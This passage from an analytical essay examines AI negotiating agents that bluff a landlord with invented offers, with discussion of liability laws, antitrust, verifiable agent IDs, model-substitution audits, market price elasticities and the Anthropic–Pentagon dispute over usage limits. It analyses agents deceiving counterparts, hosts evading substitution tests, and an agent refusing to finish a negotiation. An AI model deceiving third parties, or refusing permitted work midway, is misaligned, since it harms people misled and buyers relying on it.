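A law can bind buyers who never use a gateway, but the existing state laws and the main federal bills concentrate on catastrophes. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the state laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the federal bills.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
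|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal proposal | A new regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
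| MONITOR Act | Federal proposal | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability for some harm to third parties |

The definitions in the California and New York laws don't cover the harm to the landlord. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both laws define catastrophic risk by death, serious injury or property damage from a single incident. If ten thousand landlords each lost a few thousand dollars to separate bluffs, their losses would not meet that test. The laws also count deception as a critical safety incident, but only when a model uses it to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, not when it misleads a landlord.

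The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Whether it would cover the bluff depends on what "unintended" means. If the firm told its agent to get the rent down by any means, a court might decide that somebody had intended the lie. The provider could also argue that it sold a negotiating tool and the firm chose how to use it. The bill's sponsors are still taking comments on the text, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the plan as a minimum that states could add to, so a state could add a rule on negotiation.

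Other proposals rely on lawsuits, which the White House also prefers to new rules. Experts doubt that current US law covers agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents liable, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as a response to hacking.

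Liability could extend beyond the provider. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill under which developers, distributors and deployers could share liability according to their contribution to the harm. If courts treated a gateway as a distributor, the company running it would have its own reason to care how agents behave. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, would count anyone who "substantially modifies" a product as a developer, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A company that retrained an open-weight model to bluff might therefore be liable as a developer.

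Lawsuits deter only the harm that victims discover. Ordinary fraud law may already forbid the invented offer, but the landlord has to find out about it and prove it. Suppose the invented offer costs him $500 a month, or $6,000 over a year, and one landlord in fifty wins that sum back. The firm then saves $6,000 per landlord and pays back an average of $120. To remove the profit, a court would have to award each successful landlord 50 times his loss, or $300,000.

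### Agreements among providers

Providers could also agree to build in the same restraint, but they would risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among rivals to stop offering something their customers want would likely be challenged. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

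A pact on honest negotiation might be easier to defend. If it covered every agent, each buyer in the lease game would get 3 points instead of 1, so the providers could argue that it made their product more valuable to customers. An argument based on protecting landlords from competition would be much more like the engineers'. Either way, few companies would want to be the first to defend such a pact in court.

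Providers could cooperate more safely by developing a shared test of how models treat counterparts, publishing the scores and each deciding alone how to respond. The Agentic AI Foundation, where the same companies already maintain MCP, would be an obvious place to host the test. Providers could also lobby together for a binding law, since American antitrust law generally allows joint lobbying.

Even a lawful pact would bind only the companies that joined. Each member would gain by quietly relaxing its default. Outsiders, like the profit-seeking entrant in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, could take the customers who wanted a more aggressive agent.

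### Commitments that the other side can see

Buyers may choose restraint without being forced, because it can benefit them if the other side sees it and cooperates in return, as in Ao and Wu's model. Economists have studied the same idea with human delegates, such as managers or lawyers. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) analyses games in which players act through delegates whose contracts everyone can see. It proves that any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another can become the game's unique subgame perfect equilibrium.

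In the lease game, mutual candour is such an outcome. Each side could send an agent built to be candid with agents like itself and to mislead all others. If the firm sent a bluffing agent instead, the landlord's agent would recognise it and mislead in return, so the firm would get 1 point rather than 3.

A router undermines this commitment because it can change the model between emails. The firm could show the landlord an honest model on Monday and have a different one write to him on Tuesday. If the landlord's agent detects the swap with probability *v*, the firm can expect 5(1 − *v*) + *v* = 5 − 4*v* points from swapping. Staying honest earns it 3 points, so the commitment holds only if *v* is at least one half.

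That assumes the test is free and never gives a false alarm. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that when one player moves before the other, even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of committing first. A landlord who is sure he faces an honest agent will dismiss a warning as an error, and a firm that knows this can swap. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first move also makes a commitment worth no more than one the second player can't see. A landlord who expects honesty has no reason to pay for a check.

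Commitments can sometimes help even when the other side can't see them. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes such cases for delegation, where the benefit depends on whether the delegate has incentives or instructions, whether the players may meet again, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. The design firm will probably renew its lease with the same landlord, who can learn from experience whether the firm's emails are reliable. A buyer who deals with each seller only once has less to gain from a hidden commitment.

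### Agent identity and substitution audits

One way to make commitments visible is to give agents verifiable identities. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that people dealing with it can look up information about it. For the lease agent, the identifier would have to cover the instructions as well as the model, since an honest model may bluff if the firm tells it to. It would also need renewing with every message. A gateway could do this fairly easily, since it can log which model answered each request and sign the record.

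The landlord would still have to trust whoever signed. A related problem arises when a host bills a customer for one model and secretly runs another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why this is hard to catch. The customer sees only text, and a dishonest host can recognise test questions and answer those properly, or mix genuine answers with substituted ones. Some hosts may substitute models for innocent reasons, such as a surge in traffic.

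Detection has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any temperature, which controls how random its output is. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from 26 honest endpoints on OpenRouter, each serving one of two open-weight models, and seven endpoints serving substitutes. No honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 percent. When a substitute answered only a tenth of requests, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

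A buyer could use such a test to check that a host was running the honest model it had paid for. The landlord would find this harder, because he can't send test questions to the firm's account and may receive only five emails. If the router sent a random tenth of the firm's emails to another model, there would be a 59 percent chance that none of his five came from that model.

A firm can avoid gateways and hosts by running an open-weight model on its own or rented machines. At a hypothetical $2 an hour, twenty hours of negotiation would cost $40, far less than the $500 a month that a successful bluff saves. No gateway rule would apply, and an investigator might find no outside record of which model wrote the emails. But whatever model the firm runs, the landlord's agent can ask for a signed identity and, if none arrives, demand written proof of any competing offer before it lowers the rent.

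## How far buyers move when prices and models change

If firms seldom change the model behind an agent, a costly default can survive even when gateways make it easy to leave, and the landlord has less need of such proof. Price elasticity, the percentage change in use that follows a 1 percent change in price, measures part of how readily buyers move. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 10 percent price cut raises use by about 5 percent, so the seller's revenue falls. At −2, the same cut raises use by about 23 percent and revenue grows. If buyers respond that strongly, a provider can lose a lot of work to a cheaper rival.

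### Price and use on OpenRouter in 2025

Demirer and colleagues collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter's public pages. They compared hosts that sell the same open-weight model, so that quality differences between models couldn't distort the estimated effect of price. A host that cut its price by 1 percent relative to the others got about 1.1 percent more use (the two main estimates are −1.08 and −1.11). When the researchers ignored differences between models, the estimate was only −0.55, because better models cost more and also attract more use.

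Changing hosts leaves the model's defaults in place, so this elasticity doesn't measure the kind of switching that could affect the landlord. Buyers may not have made all these moves themselves, since they can let OpenRouter's software choose the host, partly on price. The researchers couldn't make the same comparison for closed models, whose prices barely differ between hosts and rarely change. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models.

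In a New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to measure how buyers move between providers. Lisk sorted 53 models into 20 products, such as one provider's flagship models or another's cheap ones, and followed them for 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. A product's average price changed when models joined or left it, or when customers shifted between the models in it, which gave Lisk enough price variation to estimate elasticities. They averaged −0.78.

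That elasticity depends on a guess about how much work buyers could have sent through OpenRouter but didn't. Lisk assumed it was as large as OpenRouter's actual traffic. Halving the guess changes the elasticity to −1.10, while doubling it gives the absurd result that buyers use more of a model when its price rises. So these 2025 data support only a rough estimate, somewhere around −1.

Lisk's finding about which products buyers switch to is more robust. If one closed product raises its price by 10 percent, use of another closed product rises by about 1.3 percent, and use of an open-weight product by less than 0.1 percent. On average, substitution was 15 times stronger within the open and closed groups than between them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 49. A provider of closed models such as Anthropic therefore stood to lose more usage to a price cut by OpenAI or Google than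 to one by DeepSeek. The data end in February 2026, just before open-weight models began to take a much larger share of traffic.

### Buyers with one main model

Open-weight models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones in 2025, yet most of OpenRouter's tokens went to closed models. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the open-weight share was consistently below 30 percent, but their detailed figures show it rising from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then falling back to 25 percent by December. If buyers had regarded the two kinds of model as interchangeable, open-weight models would have taken nearly all the work. Buyers presumably preferred closed models for reasons that benchmark scores don't capture.

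Demirer and colleagues studied multihoming, the use of more than one model, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers include more large, established companies than OpenRouter's. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to nearly 50 percent. But most of the firms with several models sent over 90 percent of their work to one of them. The researchers conclude that these firms were mainly experimenting.

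The Azure figures could overstate or understate how much firms spread their use across providers. OpenAI made the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm using three models often had only one provider. But a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon would look more loyal to OpenAI than it was.

Later measures also have limitations. Databricks, a data company that runs a gateway for thousands of enterprises, counts every provider a company has used since 20 July 2026. A company that tried a second provider once in late July would still count as using two in November. On Vercel's gateway, the largest customers use dozens of models, but most of the smallest applications used only one in May 2026 (Vercel, 2026).

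Buyers also change models without changing providers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost as fast as use of the new model grew. Demirer and colleagues saw little effect on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, mostly added to total use. Even so, the leading provider changed during the year. Anthropic had about half of all tokens early in 2025, Google had just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after it released a cheap coding model in August.

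### The rise of open-weight models in 2026

Vercel publishes monthly figures for its gateway. The table combines figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with the August results Kitson reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

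| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | About 61% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

Kitson gives April's token share as 13 percent, probably because Vercel revises earlier months. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put open-weight models' share of tokens above 70 percent for the first time.

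OpenRouter's traffic moved the same way. Chinese models led for the 30th week in a row in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the top nine models were Chinese, and together they processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent. One DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese. US companies also used Chinese models heavily. Forkast cites a CNBC investigation from July which found that these models handled 46 percent of the tokens that US enterprises sent through OpenRouter.

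These figures are consistent with the barrier that Lisk found between open and closed models, because most of the shift didn't require anyone to leave a provider. Nearly all the work was new: OpenRouter handled only 7.18 trillion tokens in the equivalent week of 2025, or 3.4 percent of the total in November 2026.

Anthropic and Google both lost share on Vercel's gateway in July, but only Google lost existing work. Total volume grew by 59 percent that month. Anthropic's share of tokens slipped from 32 to 30 percent, so its volume still rose by almost half. Google's share dropped from 24 to 10.7 percent, so its volume fell by about 29 percent (1.59 × 10.7 ÷ 24 = 0.71).

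The move to open-weight models also began with a minority of buyers. In June, these models processed 29 percent of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. A few large applications can shift a gateway's token share even when most firms don't switch models.

Better open-weight models explain part of the later growth. More than 90 percent of July's increase in their share of spending came from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Vercel thinks that these were the first open-weight models to do a meaningful amount of the work that closed ones had always done, and that "DeepSeek and Opus were never competing". By September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader, at 60 percent of the price.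 That 40 percent discount is much smaller than the 90 percent of 2025, although the two comparisons use different models and methods. More buyers seem to have moved from closed to open models once the open ones were close enough in quality.

### Changing models without changing providers

Vercel's larger customers often change which models they use. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their work to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. The average price per token fell by 13.6 percent because teams chose cheaper models. It would have stayed about the same if they had kept June's mix.

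New releases replace old models quickly too. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on Vercel's gateway now have a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. If a model's use halves every six weeks, about 5 percent remains after six months.

Much of this turnover is between models from the same provider. Anthropic's Opus 5 costs roughly half as much per token as its Fable 5. In August, nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back, and Kitson reports that more of them switched to Opus 5 than to any other model. Fable 5's share of all spending on the gateway fell from 13.2 to 4.9 percent, but Anthropic's total share fell by only one percentage point. A design firm that made the same switch would still have a model with Anthropic's defaults, although those defaults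 can change between versions.

A provider can therefore keep buyers who want to save money by selling them its own cheaper model. Vercel noted in August that Anthropic had no model in the lowest price range. Its least expensive model, Haiku 4.5, cost about two thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth. Anthropic has since filled that gap with Claude Haiku 5.5, which Willison lists at 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written, the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It is harder to say whether buyers who have already left for DeepSeek will come back, but a provider that competes on price has less reason to compete by making its agents more aggressive.

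### Why tokens and spending tell different stories

In July, Anthropic had 30 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and 65 percent of the spending. Dividing spending share by token share gives 2.18 for Anthropic and 0.50 for everyone else, so an average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as a rival's. By the same calculation, tokens from open-weight models cost about an eighth as much as those from closed models in August.

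A firm can change these shares without moving any work. Suppose it spends $50 a month on 10 million tokens from a Claude model to negotiate contracts. It keeps using Claude for contracts, but starts using a DeepSeek model to sort incoming mail, which takes 40 million tokens and costs $10 a month. Anthropic's share of the firm's tokens falls from 100 to 20 percent, but its share of spending falls only to 83 percent.

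Spending is a better indicator of whether a provider can afford to keep its default, since revenue pays for the next model. But Vercel calculates spending by valuing every request at the provider's published price, so if Anthropic gives its largest customers discounts, its real share of spending is smaller.

Neither tokens nor spending shows how many people deal with agents that run on each provider's models, which would be the more relevant figure for third parties. A coding agent can read millions of tokens without affecting anyone outside the firm, while a misleading email to the landlord takes a few hundred. The type of work is a rough guide to how many outsiders an agent deals with. In June, according to Vercel, Anthropic collected at least 72 percent of spending on coding agents, app generation and back-office agents. Back-office agents, which may deal with suppliers and customers,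 accounted for 5 percent of all tokens and 14 percent of all spending. These buyers are the most willing to pay for quality, and so far most of their money has stayed with Anthropic, which asks its models to be considerate.

Among personal assistants, by contrast, Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell by more than half in July, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. These assistants write to other people on their users' behalf, so many recipients may have started getting messages from a different provider's model within a month.

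The landlord also can't count on firms to buy an expensive model for legal work. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 16 cents per million tokens of input for requests in its legal category, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher). Demirer and colleagues' figures don't show what those legal requests involved, and many may have been simple. But if models in that price range write the lease agent's emails, Anthropic's hold on spending does little for the landlord.

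### The GPT-5.6 discounts

The closest thing to an experiment on price was a 2026 sale on OpenRouter. OpenAI had released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-range version; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenRouter sold Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares their use during the sale with the 19 days before it. The Jevons paradox is the idea that making a resource cheaper to use can increase total consumption of it.

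On 30 July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced permanent price cuts of 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra and attributed them to more efficient computing. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. The promotion's half-price discount applied to the new list prices, so for the rest of the promotion Terra cost 40 percent of its launch price and Luna cost 10 percent.

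For price changes this large, elasticity is easier to calculate with logarithms:

*elasticity = ln(use during ÷ use before) / ln(price during ÷ price before)*.

For Terra, that is ln 5.6 ÷ ln 0.4 = 1.72 ÷ (−0.92), or about −1.9.

| Model | Price, as a share of launch price | Daily use, compared with before | Rough elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | −1.9 |
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | −1.1 |
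| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | No price change |

If the mix of input and output stayed the same, customers spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra as before and 1.4 times as much on Luna. The response to Terra's price was stronger than either 2025 study would suggest. This is partly to be expected, because the new figures are for single models, and buyers can move to Terra from other OpenAI models as well as from rivals' models. A provider that cut all its prices together would see a smaller proportional gain.

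These estimates are uncertain because all three models were new, and use of a new model often grows quickly whatever its price. Use of Sol rose only 11 percent, which suggests that this growth was small, and allowing for it changes the elasticities only to −1.8 and −1.1. But Sol is an imperfect comparison because it was the most expensive of the three, some of its users may have moved to the discounted versions, and OpenAI made it faster on the same day that it cut the other prices.

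The changing discount matters more, because both models were only half price for the first three days. Averaging the discount over all 19 days, again in logarithms, gives elasticities of about −2.0 for Terra and −1.3 for Luna. A temporary offer can also attract work that buyers would otherwise have done later, or experiments they would not have run. The discounts clearly moved a lot of traffic, but the second digit of these elasticities is unreliable.

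Most of the share that OpenAI's Terra and Luna gained came from other providers. The two models went from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of all OpenRouter tokens, a gain of 7.1 points. Other providers lost 5.3 points, and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. (The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.) In less than three weeks, a price cut changed which provider's defaults applied to about one in twenty tokens.

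Part of what OpenAI gained during the promotion must have been new work rather than work taken from rivals, because OpenRouter found that most other providers' volume still rose slightly. Anthropic was the main exception. Its volume fell, but the aggregate figures can't show whether its customers moved to Terra or Luna.

OpenRouter also found that, of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the promotion, 32 percent used one of them again in the six days after it ended, and 18 percent used them at least as heavily as before. The investor Tunguz (2025) reported that most models on OpenRouter lose 60 to 70 percent of their users within the first month. Customers who came for the discount therefore don't seem unusually likely to leave, although six days is too short to count those who use a model only twice a month.

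After the promotion ended, average daily tokens rose to 1.38 times their level during it, which OpenRouter attributed "mostly" to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Most people who tried the models had stopped using them, at least for the moment, while a small number of heavy users had increased their use. Those who stayed still paid less than the original price because OpenAI's permanent cuts remained. Luna cost a fifth of what it had at launch.

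### From price to the cost of a default

A default that costs a buyer money acts somewhat like a price rise. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 a month on a model and loses another $20 a month because its agent shows restraint. That is equivalent to a 2 percent price rise, which would reduce use by 2 to 4 percent at elasticities between −0.8 and −1.9. If the loss were $400 a month, use would fall by 24 to 47 percent. These results are close to the two cases in the logit example, where a small cost had little effect and a large one drove away many buyers.

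The lease agent doesn't fit this calculation well, because its model bill might be only $10 a month. Losing $400 to honest negotiation would then be like a price rise from $10 to $410, far outside the range of the data. But the firm sees token prices on every invoice, and it may never learn that a bluff would have saved it $400. A buyer who responds strongly to prices could therefore respond weakly to a default that costs much more.

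### Evidence from outside the developer gateways

Payment records cover buyers who never use a gateway. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, publishes an index of what American businesses pay for AI. Fortune (2026) reported from this index in September that the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41 percent since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Frontier models' share of use dropped from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. The top 1 percent of spenders, who supply about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August.

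These figures suggest that the search for cheaper models has spread beyond developers who chose a gateway so they could switch. But part of the fall in price came from cuts like OpenAI's, and a business that leaves the frontier by moving from Fable 5 to a cheaper Claude model is still an Anthropic customer. Ramp's chief economist concludes that tokens are becoming a commodity, but Ramp has an interest in that conclusion because it also sells a router.

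Records from inside companies' software suggest less switching. Datadog sells tools that monitor applications, including each request they make to a language model. Its *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found that GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026, though OpenAI had released it in May 2024 and had already removed it from ChatGPT. Many of the same companies used several models. Teams evidently add new models for new work and leave old applications alone, perhaps because they don't want to retest something that works.

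Datadog's finding is compatible with the six-week half-life on Vercel's gateway. A few new agents can produce more tokens than hundreds of older applications, so heavy users dominate Vercel's figures, while a count of requests gives more weight to small users who rarely change their setup. If the design firm set up its lease agent in 2024 and never changed the settings, the firm would barely affect a token count, but its landlord would still be dealing with an agent that runs on 2024 defaults.

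This inertia lasts only until the provider retires the model. The firm then has to choose and test a replacement, even if it was satisfied with the old one. It will probably try the same provider's newer model first, but it now has to do most of the work that evaluating a rival's model would require. Each retirement gives competitors a chance to win customers who would otherwise have stayed.

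## Whether customers leave a provider over its restrictions

Most of the new work on developer gateways in 2026 went to cheap open-weight models, but this is weak evidence that buyers dislike restrictions, because the low prices would have attracted them anyway. Either price or restrictions could also explain the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 5, because Opus 5 is cheaper and Anthropic lets its Opus models answer some requests that its Fable models decline.

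A customer's departure is more informative when the customer names a restriction as the reason. In 2026 the US Department of Defense dropped Anthropic after the company refused to remove two limits on how the military could use Claude. Within days, many consumers deleted ChatGPT and installed Claude.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its commercial customers and allowed them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the military's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

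The Pentagon accepted these limits at first. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of two lawsuits over the dispute. In July 2025, the Pentagon also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

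Most of the dates below come from the appeals court's opinion in the other lawsuit, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth tells Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February |
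| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces that he will label the company a supply-chain risk and allows six months for the changeover |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
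| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic under one of the two laws that Hegseth used |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion under the other law, by 2 votes to 1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

(The California court dates the removal order 5 March.) A supply-chain risk label lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to sabotage or spying. At the February meeting, Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

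The Pentagon had other suppliers. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to let the military use their tools in any lawful way. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had signed a deal to put its models on classified networks.

### What the limits cost the Pentagon

The private cost of these limits to the Pentagon, the *k* in the earlier formula, looks small. The limits existed only in the contract. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them through its technology and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already bar both uses. If so, the limits prevented very little that the military could otherwise have done.

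Amodei defended the limits partly as protection for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon mainly objected to Anthropic having a say in military decisions. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained that the two categories left a large grey area. The official thought it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic, or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders, at a December 2025 meeting, expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception.

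The operation in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 also caused distrust. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns about its technology's role in the operation to Palantir, the data company that hosts Claude on secure military networks. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. But Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

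A buyer can therefore leave over a restriction that has never interfered with its work. Suppose the design firm sees a 2 percent chance each month that its agent will refuse to continue halfway through a negotiation, and thinks a refusal would cost it $10,000. The restriction then has an expected cost of $200 a month, even if the agent never refuses. A provider can reduce that cost by stating exactly what its model will and won't do.

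The Pentagon's worry had some basis. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court observed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks government users asked for. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to make it usable for the agency's work. The California court saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic handled the problem. That fits the earlier suggestion that buyers have more reason to leave when a provider won't let them remove a restraint.

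The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon punished Anthropic. The appeals court's majority attributed the exclusion to the contract term, because Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding but the Pentagon acted against it only when the talks broke down. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented on other grounds, had joined an earlier order that named Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

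The California judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that the label and the wider ban were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The evidence included an email on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, in which Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" about a new contract. On either account, the two limits put the contract at risk. It is still disputed whether they also explain the much larger penalty. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full appeals court will probably rehear the case.

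### Minutes to replace the model, months to retrain people

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes. The slow work is removing each connection to other software separately and getting the replacement through security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

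People also have to unlearn habits they formed with the old model. Claude's users had learned by trial and error which prompts worked badly and which answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they will check the new model for Claude's mistakes and miss the ones the new model makes. A firm that changes the model behind its lease agent faces the same risk on a smaller scale, because whoever reviews the emails has learned to look for the old model's errors.

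Reuters described the early resistance in a 19 March report carried by WDEZ. Palantir's Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and targeting weapons, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Developers expected to lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. Some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for work Claude had been doing. Others deliberately delayed, and one federal agency's chief information officer was betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

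Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon moved faster than that but missed both Hegseth's six-month deadline of 27 August and the removal order's 180-day deadline in early September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

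A BBC report of 5 October, published by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a change that took about seven months. Michael said in September that all Maven work had moved "months ago", which is hard to reconcile with the BBC report's description of the move from Claude as recent.

Switching costs hold a buyer back only if whoever makes the decision takes them into account. By the buyer's formula, high switching costs and a better product should have kept the Pentagon with Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". But the officials who decided to leave were not the people who had to rebuild the workflows, and one IT contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the decision. Companies can have the same problem when an executive signs the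 contract and other people use the model. This split could also help a considerate provider, if an executive who values fair dealing keeps a model that the sales team would happily replace.

Claude's quality lead may not have lasted either. In March, one contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) also cited sources who doubted that Grok could fully replace Claude. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was not a neutral judge, but this market can change a lot in six months. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official attributed the gap mainly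 to GenAI.mil, which had no API access and couldn't run agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

Michael now says it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it, and the Pentagon has moved to using several. That should make it easier for the Pentagon to leave a provider the next time they have a dispute.

### Customers who left because they had to

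Some of Anthropic's other customers left without objecting to its limits. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor who said that ten start-ups in his firm's portfolio were replacing Claude in their defence work. These start-ups had Pentagon contracts to protect, so their switch is not evidence that buyers dislike restraint.

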